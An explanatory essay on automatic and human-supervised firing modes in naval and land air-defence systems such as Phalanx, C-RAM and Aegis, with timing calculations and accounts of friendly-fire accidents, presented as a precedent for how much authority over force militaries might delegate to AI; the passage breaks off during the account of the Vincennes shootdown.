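# Automatic Firing Modes in Air and Missile Defence as a Precedent for Delegating Force to AI

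## How an air-defence engagement works and where a person can stand in it

Automatic firing modes are settings on air- and missile-defence weapons in which a computer selects a target and fires at it unless a person steps in. The best-known American weapons with such modes are Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on warships; C-RAM, which puts the same gun on land to shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs; Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers; and Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system. The oldest of these modes date from around 1980. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

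Militaries are now deciding how much authority over force to give to AI, and air-defence weapons with automatic firing modes offer decades of experience with giving some of it to machines. People draw opposite conclusions from that experience. Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, argued in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that eight decades of combat show autonomous functions make force more discriminate when militaries use them appropriately. The international-relations scholars Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and concluded that in some situations automation has left people in control in name only. Neither side disputes that the weapons fire only at narrow classes of target, in bounded areas, on rules that people wrote beforehand.

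Discussions of the air-defence record often confuse three kinds of mistake. A machine can fire by itself at the wrong object, a person can approve a machine's mistaken recommendation, or a person can misjudge the situation without any faulty recommendation from a machine. Telling them apart requires knowing what the computer and the operator each do between the first radar echo and the shot.

### One missile, from detection to assessment

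When an anti-ship missile flies low over the sea towards a destroyer, the engagement sequence consists of the steps from detecting the missile to attacking it and judging the result. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) accordingly groups a warship's equipment into components that detect, control and engage.

The radar detects the missile, but its receiver also picks up echoes from waves, rain and land. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes sea trials in which a layer of air near the surface trapped the radar beam and brought back echoes from several hundred miles away, which appeared on the system as if they were close by. Raw echoes arrive too fast for any operator to sift, so people influence detection mainly beforehand, by choosing which sensors to run and where to point them.

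The computer then combines successive echoes into a track, a running record of an object's position, speed and course. Each track should represent one object, but two missiles close together can merge into one track, and one missile seen by two radars can become two tracks. The computer also smooths out measurement noise. More smoothing gives a steadier and better prediction of where the object will be in half a minute, but makes the track lag when the object swerves. Bath notes that most combat systems therefore filter the same measurements differently for different jobs. An operator can compare the tracks with other ships' reports and question a track that looks doubtful.

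The Ship Self-Defense System, which the US Navy built for aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, gives each track a score for confidence that it is real. Prengaman and colleagues explain that the score is the logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of the same quality. A radar that starts one false track every 24 hours gives a new track a score of log 24, or 1.38. Further detections raise the score, misses lower it, and the computer can act on the track only once the score passes a set threshold.

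A good score shows that something is there. Classification is the judgement of what type of object it is, such as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or a piece of debris. Identification is the judgement of whether it is friendly, hostile or unknown. Speed, height and flight path are strong evidence of an object's type, but identification needs other evidence because a friendly fighter and an enemy one can fly exactly alike.

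The main electronic aid to identification is IFF (identification friend or foe). The defender's equipment transmits a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should send back the correct reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code, and civilian airliners do not carry the military codes at all. A mistake in classification can also affect identification. If the computer classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, it may apply rules meant for objects with nobody aboard.

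People can add the most at this point. An operator may know the airline timetable, hear a pilot on the radio, or remember that a friendly patrol is due back. Navies store some of this knowledge in the computer in advance as rules, which they call doctrine. Bath's example is identification doctrine, which specifies the further sensor evidence needed to identify an object in a given setting. But he wrote that combining such background knowledge numerically with live radar data was still a challenge for new designs. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne noted that dense civilian air traffic in coastal waters makes it harder for both computers and operators to sort hostile, neutral and friendly tracks.

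Next the computer ranks the threats, usually by how soon each could hit something, and assigns weapons to them according to what is in range, how likely each weapon is to work and how many rounds remain. It updates the ranking and assignments as new tracks appear. An officer can overrule the ranking, for instance to protect a crowded troopship first, or hold back scarce missiles. After the shot, the next step is to assess whether the target broke up or the ship needs to fire again. A confident assessment saves ammunition and avoids losing seconds to doubt. An operator with a camera view or a lookout's report can sometimes supply information that the radar cannot.

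### Three forms of human control

The forms of control differ most clearly in what happens when the operator does nothing. Under per-shot approval, no weapon fires, because a person must act before each engagement. Under supervised operation, the weapon fires unless the person watching stops it. Military writers call these arrangements "in the loop" and "on the loop". Some weapons allow no intervention once active. Work cites CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979, which listened for submarines and released a torpedo at any that matched its stored acoustic signature. Its safety depended on where the Navy laid it. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew to keep away.

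Supervised operation needs standing engagement authority, which is advance permission for the machine to fire at any target that meets set conditions. A person still decides, but does so before anyone can know exactly which object will meet those conditions.

Writers apply the terms differently, partly for substantive reasons. Bode and Watts place a person who approves a target chosen by the computer "on the loop", although nothing fires without that approval. They argue that when the system runs at machine speed, the operator has no time to form a separate view, so approval can shrink into a veto with a time limit. That is a fair warning about the quality of approval, but what happens by default still matters a good deal. If the operator freezes or is looking at another screen, a system that requires approval will not fire, but one that fires unless vetoed will.

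One system can use several of these modes at once. Prengaman and colleagues print a sample rule for the Ship Self-Defense System that puts a short-range missile and the Phalanx gun on automatic against airborne tracks moving at 500 knots or more, while decoys stay on semi-automatic. The rule sets the identity threshold at "unknown", so the computer does not need to establish that the object is hostile. It selects targets mainly by speed, together with an IFF criterion that is stricter for the missile than for the gun. Operators attach such rules to particular sectors around the ship, so a crew could allow automatic fire towards the open sea and require approval towards a coast with an airport. Patriot also has semi-automatic and automatic modes, and Work stresses that both Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the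 area.

Designers also demand more certainty when a system relies less on a human check. In the scheme that Prengaman and colleagues report, the Navy's ship-defence engineers accepted one false recommendation to a human operator in a certain number of hours (the number is classified). They wanted errors to be ten times rarer for an automatic burst from the gun and a hundred times rarer for an automatic missile launch. The reasoning is sensible, but it means that a semi-automatic system may give its operator far more false recommendations than the automatic version would act on, so its safety depends on the operator's readiness to reject them.

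### The time budget

The case for automatic fire rests on a calculation of how far away a radar can detect a low-flying missile. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves, so a missile close to the water stays hidden below the horizon until it is near. The engineering reference RF Essentials gives the horizon distance as √(2kRh₁) + √(2kRh₂), where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target, and k is about 4/3, to account for the slight bending of radar beams in air. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, this reduces to 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂).

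If the radar is 16 m above the sea and the missile is at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 86 seconds. At 900 m/s, it takes 29 seconds.

Those seconds have to cover tracking, the decision to fire and the interceptor's flight. Suppose the computer needs 5 seconds to form a reliable track, an automatic decision takes 2 seconds, and the ship's interceptor averages 600 m/s. Prengaman and colleagues give 15 seconds as typical for a manual decision. These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any real ship's performance.

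| Missile speed | Decision time | Missile's distance at launch of interceptor | Distance at interception | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 15 s (person) | 19.7 km | 13.1 km | 44 s |
| 300 m/s | 2 s (computer) | 23.6 km | 15.7 km | 52 s |
| 900 m/s | 15 s (person) | 7.7 km | 3.1 km | 3 s |
| 900 m/s | 2 s (computer) | 19.4 km | 7.8 km | 9 s |

Keeping a person in the loop barely weakens the defence against one subsonic missile. If the first interceptor misses, the person can assess the result, take another 15 seconds to decide and fire again. Against the supersonic missile, the person has time for only one shot, which meets the target 3 km away and leaves three seconds if it misses. Automatic fire more than doubles that distance and leaves time for a second interceptor close behind the first, or for the gun. The margin is tighter in Prengaman and colleagues' example,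 where the horizon is 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and the missile covers half a nautical mile per second. That leaves 20 seconds in all, and a manual decision would take 15 of them.

Earlier detection helps only so much, because the missile keeps closing while the defender reacts and the interceptor flies out. In an example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, the defender detects a missile at 56 km, takes 10 seconds to react and fires an interceptor that flies at the speed of sound. If the missile flies at the same speed, the two meet 26 km out. If it flies three times as fast, they meet at 11 km. According to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), some cruise missiles of the time already combined speed, low altitude and a small radar signature to leave the defender a single launch.

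A saturation attack sends more weapons than operators can handle one by one, and modern missiles can adjust their speed or route to arrive together. With the figures above, a single operator who spends 15 seconds on each decision finishes the first 20 seconds after detection, the second at 35, the third at 50 and the fourth at 65. That is barely fast enough to engage four subsonic missiles; a fifth would be under 2 km away when the interceptor meant for it left the ship. If the missiles are supersonic, the operator finishes the second decision more than six seconds after the second missile has hit. A computer that takes two seconds per decision would order seven shots before the operator finished the first.

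Real crews share the work and can approve several targets together, so the comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. A faster decision also does not help if the shot then has to wait for equipment. Boord and Hoffman point out that launchers usually release weapons one at a time, at fixed intervals, and Ousborne noted that many ships had few fire-control channels, the equipment that guides missiles onto their targets.

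Still, lost seconds can mean fewer shots, which make a ship much less likely to stop a whole raid. Bath gives a simplified formula for the chance of destroying every missile in a raid: [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]ᵐ, where p is the chance that one shot works, n is the number of shots available against each missile and m is the number of missiles. If each shot has a 70% chance of working and five missiles attack, the ship stops the entire raid 87% of the time with three shots at each missile, 62% with two and 17% with one. The formula assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently, which is optimistic because whatever defeats one interceptor may well defeat the next of the same type. That is one reason ships carry several kinds of weapon.

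*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), by a student team at the US Naval Postgraduate School, splits the sequence into 17 functions and rates the risk of automating each to determine which should stay with people. The team would fully automate data collection and initial detection, but have a person choose the method of attack and check where friendly forces are. This allocation proved too slow even for a scenario lasting 9.7 minutes, and for one lasting 1.5 minutes they modelled every step as automatic. They estimated human response times without timing any operators, by dividing a slow scenario of nearly an hour equally among the 17 functions. This gave a person almost three and a half minutes for each function, however trivial. The result therefore supports only the more modest point that delays add up when a person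 has to act at several steps.

By the same arithmetic, time pressure justifies standing authority to fire at particular kinds of target, but it is a much weaker reason to fire without approval at something slow and high. An aircraft at 10,000 m rises above the destroyer's horizon more than 400 km away, so the radar's power limits how far away the ship can detect it. Jones and colleagues put the range of the main Aegis radar at 310 km, which an airliner at 250 m/s needs about 20 minutes to cover. A hypersonic missile in their scenarios covers the same distance in a minute and a half.

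### From kamikaze raids to naval computers

Crews faced the saturation problem before they had computers to help them. In 1945, off Okinawa, Japanese pilots flew their aircraft into American ships in intense raids, making each plane in effect a guided missile steered by a person. As Bode and Watts recount, the Mark 14 gunsight corrected automatically for the distance a target would travel before the shells arrived, but a gunner still had to follow the aircraft by eye and decide to shoot. According to Work, the American move towards autonomous functions in large air-defence systems began with these raids, and the threat of atomic attack on the United States soon made it more urgent.

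To meet that threat, the United States built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which directed its continental air defence from the late 1950s. SAGE's computers took in reports from radars around the country's borders, formed tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each intruder. The operators then gave the order. Later versions could send updates straight to the interceptors without a person relaying them. In 1956 the Navy began work on a smaller, similar system for its task forces, the Naval Tactical Data System. Both systems automated tracking first and left the order to engage to people. Pressure to automate more at sea grew after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles in 1967. By the end of the 1970s the US Navy had accepted Phalanx, a gun that could carry out a whole engagement on its own.

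## Phalanx and C-RAM: guns that fire on their own within set limits

Phalanx is a single unit, bolted to a ship's deck, that carries out the whole engagement sequence. It has a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radars, a computer and a drum of ammunition, and it needs little from the ship beyond electricity, cooling water and a heading. General Dynamics developed it from an Army anti-aircraft gun, and the US Navy put the first production guns aboard the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* in 1980. The fullest public description is on NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, on a page last updated in 2009. A US Navy training text, Integrated Publishing's *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, covers the same engagement steps more briefly.

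### From first echo to ceasefire

The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps each bearing every two-thirds of a second. A missile flying at 300 m/s moves 200 m between sweeps. The computer starts tracking an object at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and applies three tests. It discards any object moving away from the ship. It uses the object's heading and speed to work out whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship. It also checks that the speed lies between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can change.

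None of these tests determines who the object belongs to, and Phalanx does not recognise IFF replies. A friendly jet flying fast and low towards the ship could therefore pass all three. The crew has to protect the jet by other means, such as warning the pilot off or taking the gun out of automatic mode.

The computer ranks the tracks that remain and can handle up to six at once. At about 5 nautical miles, the second radar, which directs the gun, locks onto the most urgent threat. At about 2 nautical miles, the gun opens fire at 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, depending on the version. The naval bullets have cores of tungsten or depleted uranium and contain no explosive. They destroy a missile by setting off its warhead or by damaging its body so badly that the airflow tears it apart.

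Phalanx corrects its aim as it fires, whereas most guns rely on a prediction of where the target will be. Its radar tracks both the missile and the outgoing bullets, and the computer shifts the gun until the two meet. The Navy's training material, as reproduced by Integrated Publishing, calls this "closed-loop spotting" and ranks it as the weapon's main technical achievement. According to NavWeaps, the third bullet is usually on target. If the figure is right, it reflects good initial aim, because at the higher rate of fire the first bullet has travelled only about 30 m when the third leaves the barrel, and there is hardly any miss for the radar to measure. Correction matters more over the rest of the burst, because a bullet needs at least 1.3 seconds to travel 1.5 km and the gun fires about 100 more in that time.

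The computer counts a target as destroyed when it disappears from the radar, or when its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The gun keeps firing until then, before moving to the next threat or stopping. Continuing to fire is sensible because a damaged missile might still reach the ship, but it is risky if another ship is behind the wreckage.

### Who sets the mode, and what can stop the gun

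In automatic mode the computer carries out every step above on its own, which is supervised operation if someone is at the controls. In manual mode it does everything up to the shot, then displays "recommend fire" and waits for the operator, which is per-shot approval. In standby the gun does not engage.

Block 1B, a version that entered service in 1999, added an infrared camera and the ability to shoot at small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. The U.S. Navy calls the arrangement for these targets "man-in-the-loop", and RTX's *Last line of defense*, the manufacturer's page on the gun, describes control stations where operators can see and identify a target before engaging it. There is time for this largely because these targets are slower than missiles. A motorboat travelling at 20 m/s, or about 39 knots, takes about three minutes to cover the last 2 nautical miles, which gives an operator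 time to check whether it is a fishing boat.

The main control panel is in the combat information centre, the room from which officers command the ship in combat. A second panel near the gun is for checks. According to the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, the tactical action officer on duty in the centre represents the captain in using weapons and defending the ship, so the captain, that officer or someone acting on their orders chooses the mode. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, found that crews use automatic mode when they expect too little time to deliberate. Selecting it gives the system standing authority to engage anything that passes the three tests.

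The operator can still use a manual override to make the gun hold fire and break off an engagement. Software and mechanical stops also block the gun from firing in sectors where it would hit the ship's own structure. These stops follow the shape of the ship, so they don't protect other vessels or aircraft nearby. On British firing ranges, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the officer in charge and the safety supervisors to know the firing cut-outs of every automated gun under their control.

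Following a target is separate from having permission to shoot at it. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a video in which a Phalanx on an amphibious ship swings its barrel after a passing airliner and then lowers it without firing. ("CIWS", for close-in weapon system, is the general name for such guns.)

### Seconds to decide

The distances that NavWeaps gives translate into the following times to impact, for the same two missile speeds as in the destroyer example earlier.

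| Step | Distance from ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar starts a track | 18.5 km | 62 s | 21 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 10 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 4 s |
| Missile enters effective range | 1.5 km | 5 s | 1.7 s |

The last row uses NavWeaps' figure for effective range. The Federation of American Scientists lists the official range as classified.

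Suppose an operator starts to consider a subsonic missile when the tracking radar locks on, and again takes 15 seconds to decide. At best, the answer comes about three seconds before the gun would have opened fire, so waiting for approval doesn't delay it. If waves or a late detection delay the recommendation until the missile is 3.7 km away, the missile hits the ship before the operator has decided. Against the supersonic missile, an operator who begins at lock-on is almost five seconds too late. The system can keep human approval only by asking for it at the first track, when the evidence about the object is weakest.

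The gun has very little time to fire. At 4,500 rounds a minute, it can fire about 375 bullets at the subsonic missile over the last 1.5 km, and about 125 at the supersonic one.

On 30 January 2024, a Houthi missile came within a mile of the American destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships in the Red Sea for several months, and US destroyers had shot down its earlier missiles at eight miles or more, officials said in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. The Navy had not used the Phalanx since it began intercepting Houthi missiles. In Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, retired Navy captain Carl Schuster put the missile's speed at about 600 mph and estimated that it was four seconds from impact after the gun had fired for two or three seconds. By those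 figures, the missile was about 1.1 km away when it broke up, and the gun had fired between 150 and 225 rounds.

The defence official who confirmed the engagement in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to explain why the *Gravely*'s longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, another retired captain, suggested that it might have been flying so low that the ship detected it late. Neither Military Times nor Lendon reported which mode the gun was in. Four seconds is too short for a considered decision, but an operator could have approved the shot earlier, so the timing does not prove that the gun was on automatic.

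Even a successful shot at that distance carries some danger because, according to Schuster, large pieces of a missile can fly 500 m after it breaks up. He estimated that about 2% of the debris from a subsonic missile like this one might reach the ship, and up to 70% from a supersonic or ballistic missile. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a Navy article from September 2025, still presents Phalanx as the last line of defence, built to respond faster than a person can, but names no combat engagement.

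Keeping Phalanx in standby by default protects friendly aircraft, but it leaves the ship exposed when the crew does not realise it is under attack. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet anti-ship missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby and never fired.

Other navies faced the same problem and built similar guns. The Dutch Goalkeeper, a 30 mm gun that the Netherlands ordered for its ships in 1985, reacts in five to six seconds and also runs automatically from detection to destruction, then selects the next target. Russia's AK-630M, in service since 1979, can do the same. According to some of the descriptions that Watts and Bode collected, it needs no human supervision, while in another an operator supervises it from a command centre. Both could be true, since one concerns what the gun can do and the other how a crew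 uses it. Watts and Bode caution that the rules of engagement for such weapons are mostly unknown. A modernised AK-630M is also advertised for use against a much wider range of targets, including troops in the open and firing positions on shore. An operator can direct AK-630M fire at the shore from an optical post.

### C-RAM: the same gun over a crowded base

In 2004 the US Army accepted an urgent request for a defence against the rockets and mortar bombs that insurgents were firing at its bases in Iraq. It put Phalanx on a trailer with its own generators and had the first guns there by the summer of 2005. C-RAM stands for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. The Army's equipment handbook *Weapon Systems 2011* divides the programme into three parts, which sense an attack, warn the people under it and intercept the projectile. By 2008 more than 30 guns were protecting bases in the region.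 A spokesman for the manufacturer claimed the guns had defeated 105 attacks, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number that got through.

A ship in open water usually has few bystanders nearby, whereas a base has helicopters overhead and often a city outside the fence. The Army's main change was to supply the gun with data from other sensors. The U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) lists two kinds of radar in a C-RAM unit. A small mortar-detecting radar covers about 7.5 km in every direction and estimates where a projectile came from and where it will land. The other radar, Sentinel, tracks aircraft and can query them by IFF (identification friend or foe), which the gun cannot do. The unit can also use the artillery's own radars. A command computer combines the radar data into one air picture, alerts the gun and sends it engagement commands.

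Unlike the naval gun, C-RAM checks where a projectile is predicted to land and intercepts it only if that point is inside the area the unit protects. Predicting the landing point should also make it harder to confuse a helicopter with a mortar bomb, because an unpowered projectile follows a predictable arc and a piloted helicopter does not. A helicopter could still be in the line of fire, so a person or software must also compare aircraft tracks with the direction in which the gun is about to shoot.

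The naval Phalanx's rounds would fall back to earth intact, so C-RAM fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out. Fragments still fall, but live ammunition does not land on the base or its neighbours.

Published accounts conflict on whether a soldier must consent before the gun fires. The Army's manual describes the gun's radar as providing "autonomous target detection and engagement". Defense One (2025) reported that the current Phalanx shoots at incoming objects without human permission, although its example was a ship. But the same Army manual says the platoon leader can ask the base commander for "engagement authorization". That could mean approval of each shot or permission given in advance. It could also refer to return fire, because the passage also covers locating the launch point and clearing fire against it. RTX states that on land the infrared camera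 helps to identify and confirm incoming threats, which suggests that someone looks at the image but not that the gun needs that person's approval to fire. Units may well have followed different rules at different bases.

A mortar attack can leave a soldier a little time to decide whether the gun should fire. Suppose a mortar fires a bomb at 200 m/s and an angle of 60 degrees. Ignoring air resistance, the flight lasts 2v sin θ/g, or 35 seconds, where v is the launch speed, θ the angle and g the acceleration of gravity. The bomb lands 3.5 km away. If the gun stands beside the target and has the same effective range as at sea, it can hit the bomb only in the last nine seconds. If the radars take ten seconds to detect the bomb and predict its landing point, the soldier has about 16 seconds to check for aircraft and give or refuse consent. A faster rocket on a flatter path would leave less time.

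Germany's MANTIS, a 35 mm system designed to protect German bases in Afghanistan, divides tasks between operators and machine more clearly. According to Watts and Bode, operators assess the airspace and decide whether to activate the guns. The system then fires without further human involvement unless the operators shut it down, which they can do quickly if it picks a wrong target or the situation changes.

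### Three accidents

Phalanx has had accidents in both automatic and manual mode. In October 1989 the amphibious ship USS *El Paso* fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the American east coast. By the usual account, the gun hit the drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Bullets struck the bridge of another amphibious ship, USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and wounding another sailor. A second burst that nobody ordered suggests the gun was in automatic mode, but this is an inference from its behaviour. Such a burst would fit the rule that Phalanx keeps firing until the target disappears or visibly breaks up.

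The evidence about the mode is better for an incident on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The frigate USS *Jarrett* was near the battleship USS *Missouri* off Kuwait, with its Phalanx on automatic, when the *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that decoy a missile's radar. The *Jarrett*'s gun locked onto the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*, about 5 km away, without injuring anyone. Chaff drifts with the wind, so it should have failed the minimum-speed test, which is consistent with NavWeaps' description of the event as a malfunction. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* also counts one Phalanx incident in that war.

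Accounts differ on what prompted the chaff. Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the *Missouri* that morning. *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)*, by the Navy's official historian (Cox, 2021), records that one fell into the sea and the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down the other. NavWeaps places the *Jarrett*'s burst in the same attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it in a second alarm that afternoon, after the *Gloucester* had left. In this version, the crew of another British ship warned of a missile after seeing smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The second account is more specific about which ships were present. If it is right, there was no missile, and the *Jarrett*'s gun, which had standing authority to fire, shot at a decoy that people had launched after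 misreading the smoke.

In the third accident, a person had to approve each shot. On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* was practising against a target towed by a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft. The ship's Phalanx locked onto the aircraft and shot it down, and both crew members ejected safely. The review board concluded that the gun was in manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire before the A-6 was clear of the area the gun could reach. A mechanical fault had been suspected at first, as The War Zone's *The last time a Japanese warship shot down a U.S. Navy plane* recounts. Watts and Bode report the same finding as the board but take it from NavWeaps, so their account is not independent confirmation.

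In the *Yugiri* case, the radar tracked the wrong object, and an officer whose approval should have caught the mistake gave the order to fire too soon. Radar errors of this kind predate automatic guns. The NavWeaps writer recalls a 1967 exercise aboard the destroyer USS *Halsey Powell* in which the fire-control radar began to follow a tow cable towards the aircraft. A 5-inch shell burst halfway along the cable, and the tow plane's crew called off the exercise and flew home.

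In all three accidents, the gun's short range and small magazine limited the possible harm. At 4,500 rounds a minute, a full drum of 1,550 rounds lasts 21 seconds, and reloading the earliest version could take from 10 to 30 minutes. A Phalanx that malfunctions with nobody at the controls therefore cannot fire for long, and its naval bullets fall into the sea within about 5.5 km. But that is almost four times the distance at which the gun is effective against a missile, and a circle of that radius covers about 95 square kilometres. The *Missouri* was near the edge of that circle, while the A-6 and the officer on the *Iwo Jima*'s bridge were well inside it.

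## Aegis: rules of fire written in advance by the ship's captain

A Phalanx applies the same three tests on every ship, with speed limits its operator can adjust, but the captain of an Aegis ship decides what the tests are. Aegis links a cruiser's or destroyer's main radar to its weapons against aircraft, ships and submarines. It entered service in 1983, and by 2018 more than eighty American warships carried it. Its missiles reach far beyond the few kilometres covered by the Phalanx's 20 mm gun, so a badly written rule endangers aircraft over a much larger area.

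A computer called Command and Decision controls what the radar and weapons do about each track. It follows doctrine statements, which are stored rules for handling tracks that meet given conditions. Aegis crews can write rules for each deployment, as Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018), whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had only a handful of modes, whose rules other people had written years before. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, watched crews use Aegis at the Navy's training centre for the system in Dahlgren, Virginia.

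### The four settings

Aegis starts from a manual setting. A captain who wants more automation activates one of three types of doctrine.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do before a missile leaves | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects | Direct the engagement and order the shot | No shot |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Complete it and decide to fire | No shot |
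| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire | No shot |
| Auto-Special | Carries the engagement through to firing | Nothing, but can intervene | The ship fires |

The names are misleading, because Auto SM sounds automatic and still requires per-shot approval. Only Auto-Special gives the computer standing engagement authority.

Crews can mix the settings, as on the Ship Self-Defense System. One statement can put aircraft under Auto SM while another puts cruise missiles, which give less warning, under Auto-Special. They can switch statements on one at a time or in packages.

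### A cruise missile and an airliner meet the same rule

The following statement is invented and much simpler than a real one. Under it, Command and Decision fires two missiles in Auto-Special at any track that meets all seven conditions. The cruise missile is the subsonic one from the earlier examples, flying at 300 m/s, 5 m above the sea. The airliner is cruising at 250 m/s at an altitude of 10,000 m, on a route directly over the ship.

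| Condition | Cruise missile | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is anything except friendly | Unknown: met | Unknown: met |
| No valid IFF reply, military or civilian | No reply: met | Civilian reply: not met |
| Speed of at least 500 knots | 583 knots: met | 486 knots: not met |
| Altitude below 300 m | 5 m: met | 10,000 m: not met |
| Course passes within 2 km of the ship | Straight at it: met | Directly overhead: met |
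| Distance under 25 km | Met 83 seconds before impact | Met as it approaches |
| Bearing towards the open sea | Met | Met |
| **Result** | **The computer fires** | **No automatic shot** |

Any one of the three unmet conditions would spare the airliner, but the altitude condition is the most reliable, because an airliner has no reason to be below 300 m except near an airport. Radar measures speed over the ground, so a tailwind of 14 knots would push this airliner past the speed threshold, and its IFF equipment could fail.

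Friendly fighters are harder to protect. A jet that returns to its carrier low and fast with broken IFF equipment meets every condition for firing unless somebody has marked it as friendly. The captain could require a higher speed or exclude the sector from which friendly aircraft return, but either change could also exclude enemy missiles. The rule already excludes slow attack drones, so the ship would need another rule, or a person, to deal with them.

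### From first draft to launch

Work on the statements begins months before a ship deploys. According to Scharre, officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis form a doctrine review board, which studies the expected missions, the intelligence and the region. The board recommends statements to the captain, who approves them. A destroyer bound for the Western Pacific may carry different rules from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ.

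Crews usually sort the statements into two groups. Non-saturation doctrine is for times when operators can examine each threat. Saturation doctrine, which includes Auto-Special, is for raids that could overwhelm them. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training centre, told Scharre that he grouped his saturation statements so that one button would activate them all. His crew first checked how the statements overlapped. That check matters because a track can meet the conditions of several statements at once, and statements that are sensible separately could have an unexpected effect together.

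When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew tests the statements against real traffic, with the weapons disabled by the key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is out, or in place with the light red, no voltage can reach the weapons. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes them live. With the switch at red, the crew can activate a statement and see whether an airliner, a fishing boat or an odd radar echo would have triggered a shot. This is a good way to find a rule that conflicts with everyday traffic, but it can't show how the rule will treat an aircraft that nobody flew during the test, or what will happen if the IFF equipment breaks later.

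Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain has delegated that power in written orders to the tactical action officer on watch. Galluch had 18 years of experience when he took command of his destroyer, and he described spending months at a time in the Gulf with tested doctrine statements ready but none active. He thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. But several cruise missiles may arrive from different directions while a watch of ten or twelve people is also controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats, and he said "there comes a time when you can get overwhelmed".

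At Dahlgren, Galluch's sailors showed Scharre all four settings on simulated targets. In manual, they identified the threat, prepared the shot and launched in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. They repeated the shot in Auto SM. For Auto-Special, they activated the doctrine but left the Fire Inhibit Switch at red, so nothing could fire until the tactical action officer turned the key. When the officer did, the missiles launched within a few seconds, and the officer turned the key back to red. In the last run, Galluch let the computer fire and then ordered the crew to abort. They pressed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile destroyed itself in flight.

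Scharre took this as proof that the crew kept control even in Auto-Special. It shows that the controls exist and that trained people use them readily, but the sailors faced one expected target at a time, in a classroom. The officer turned the key for each shot, in effect approving each one, which would defeat the purpose of Auto-Special in a saturation attack. There the key would have to stay at green, and turning it back to red to save one aircraft would also stop the ship from firing at anything else. An abort button works only if somebody realises that the target is wrong before the missile arrives.

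By these timings, a crew could also engage the missile without Auto-Special. In the earlier example of a destroyer, an interceptor and a subsonic missile, the interceptor would meet the missile about 4 km from the ship if a manual launch took a minute, or about 10 km away if a Semi-Auto launch took 30 seconds.

### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, so it could compare the computer's record of the aircraft with the crew's memories.

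The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's radar detected the airliner straight away, 47 nautical miles off and heading towards it. An operator labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the identification supervisor announced that it was an F-14 fighter.

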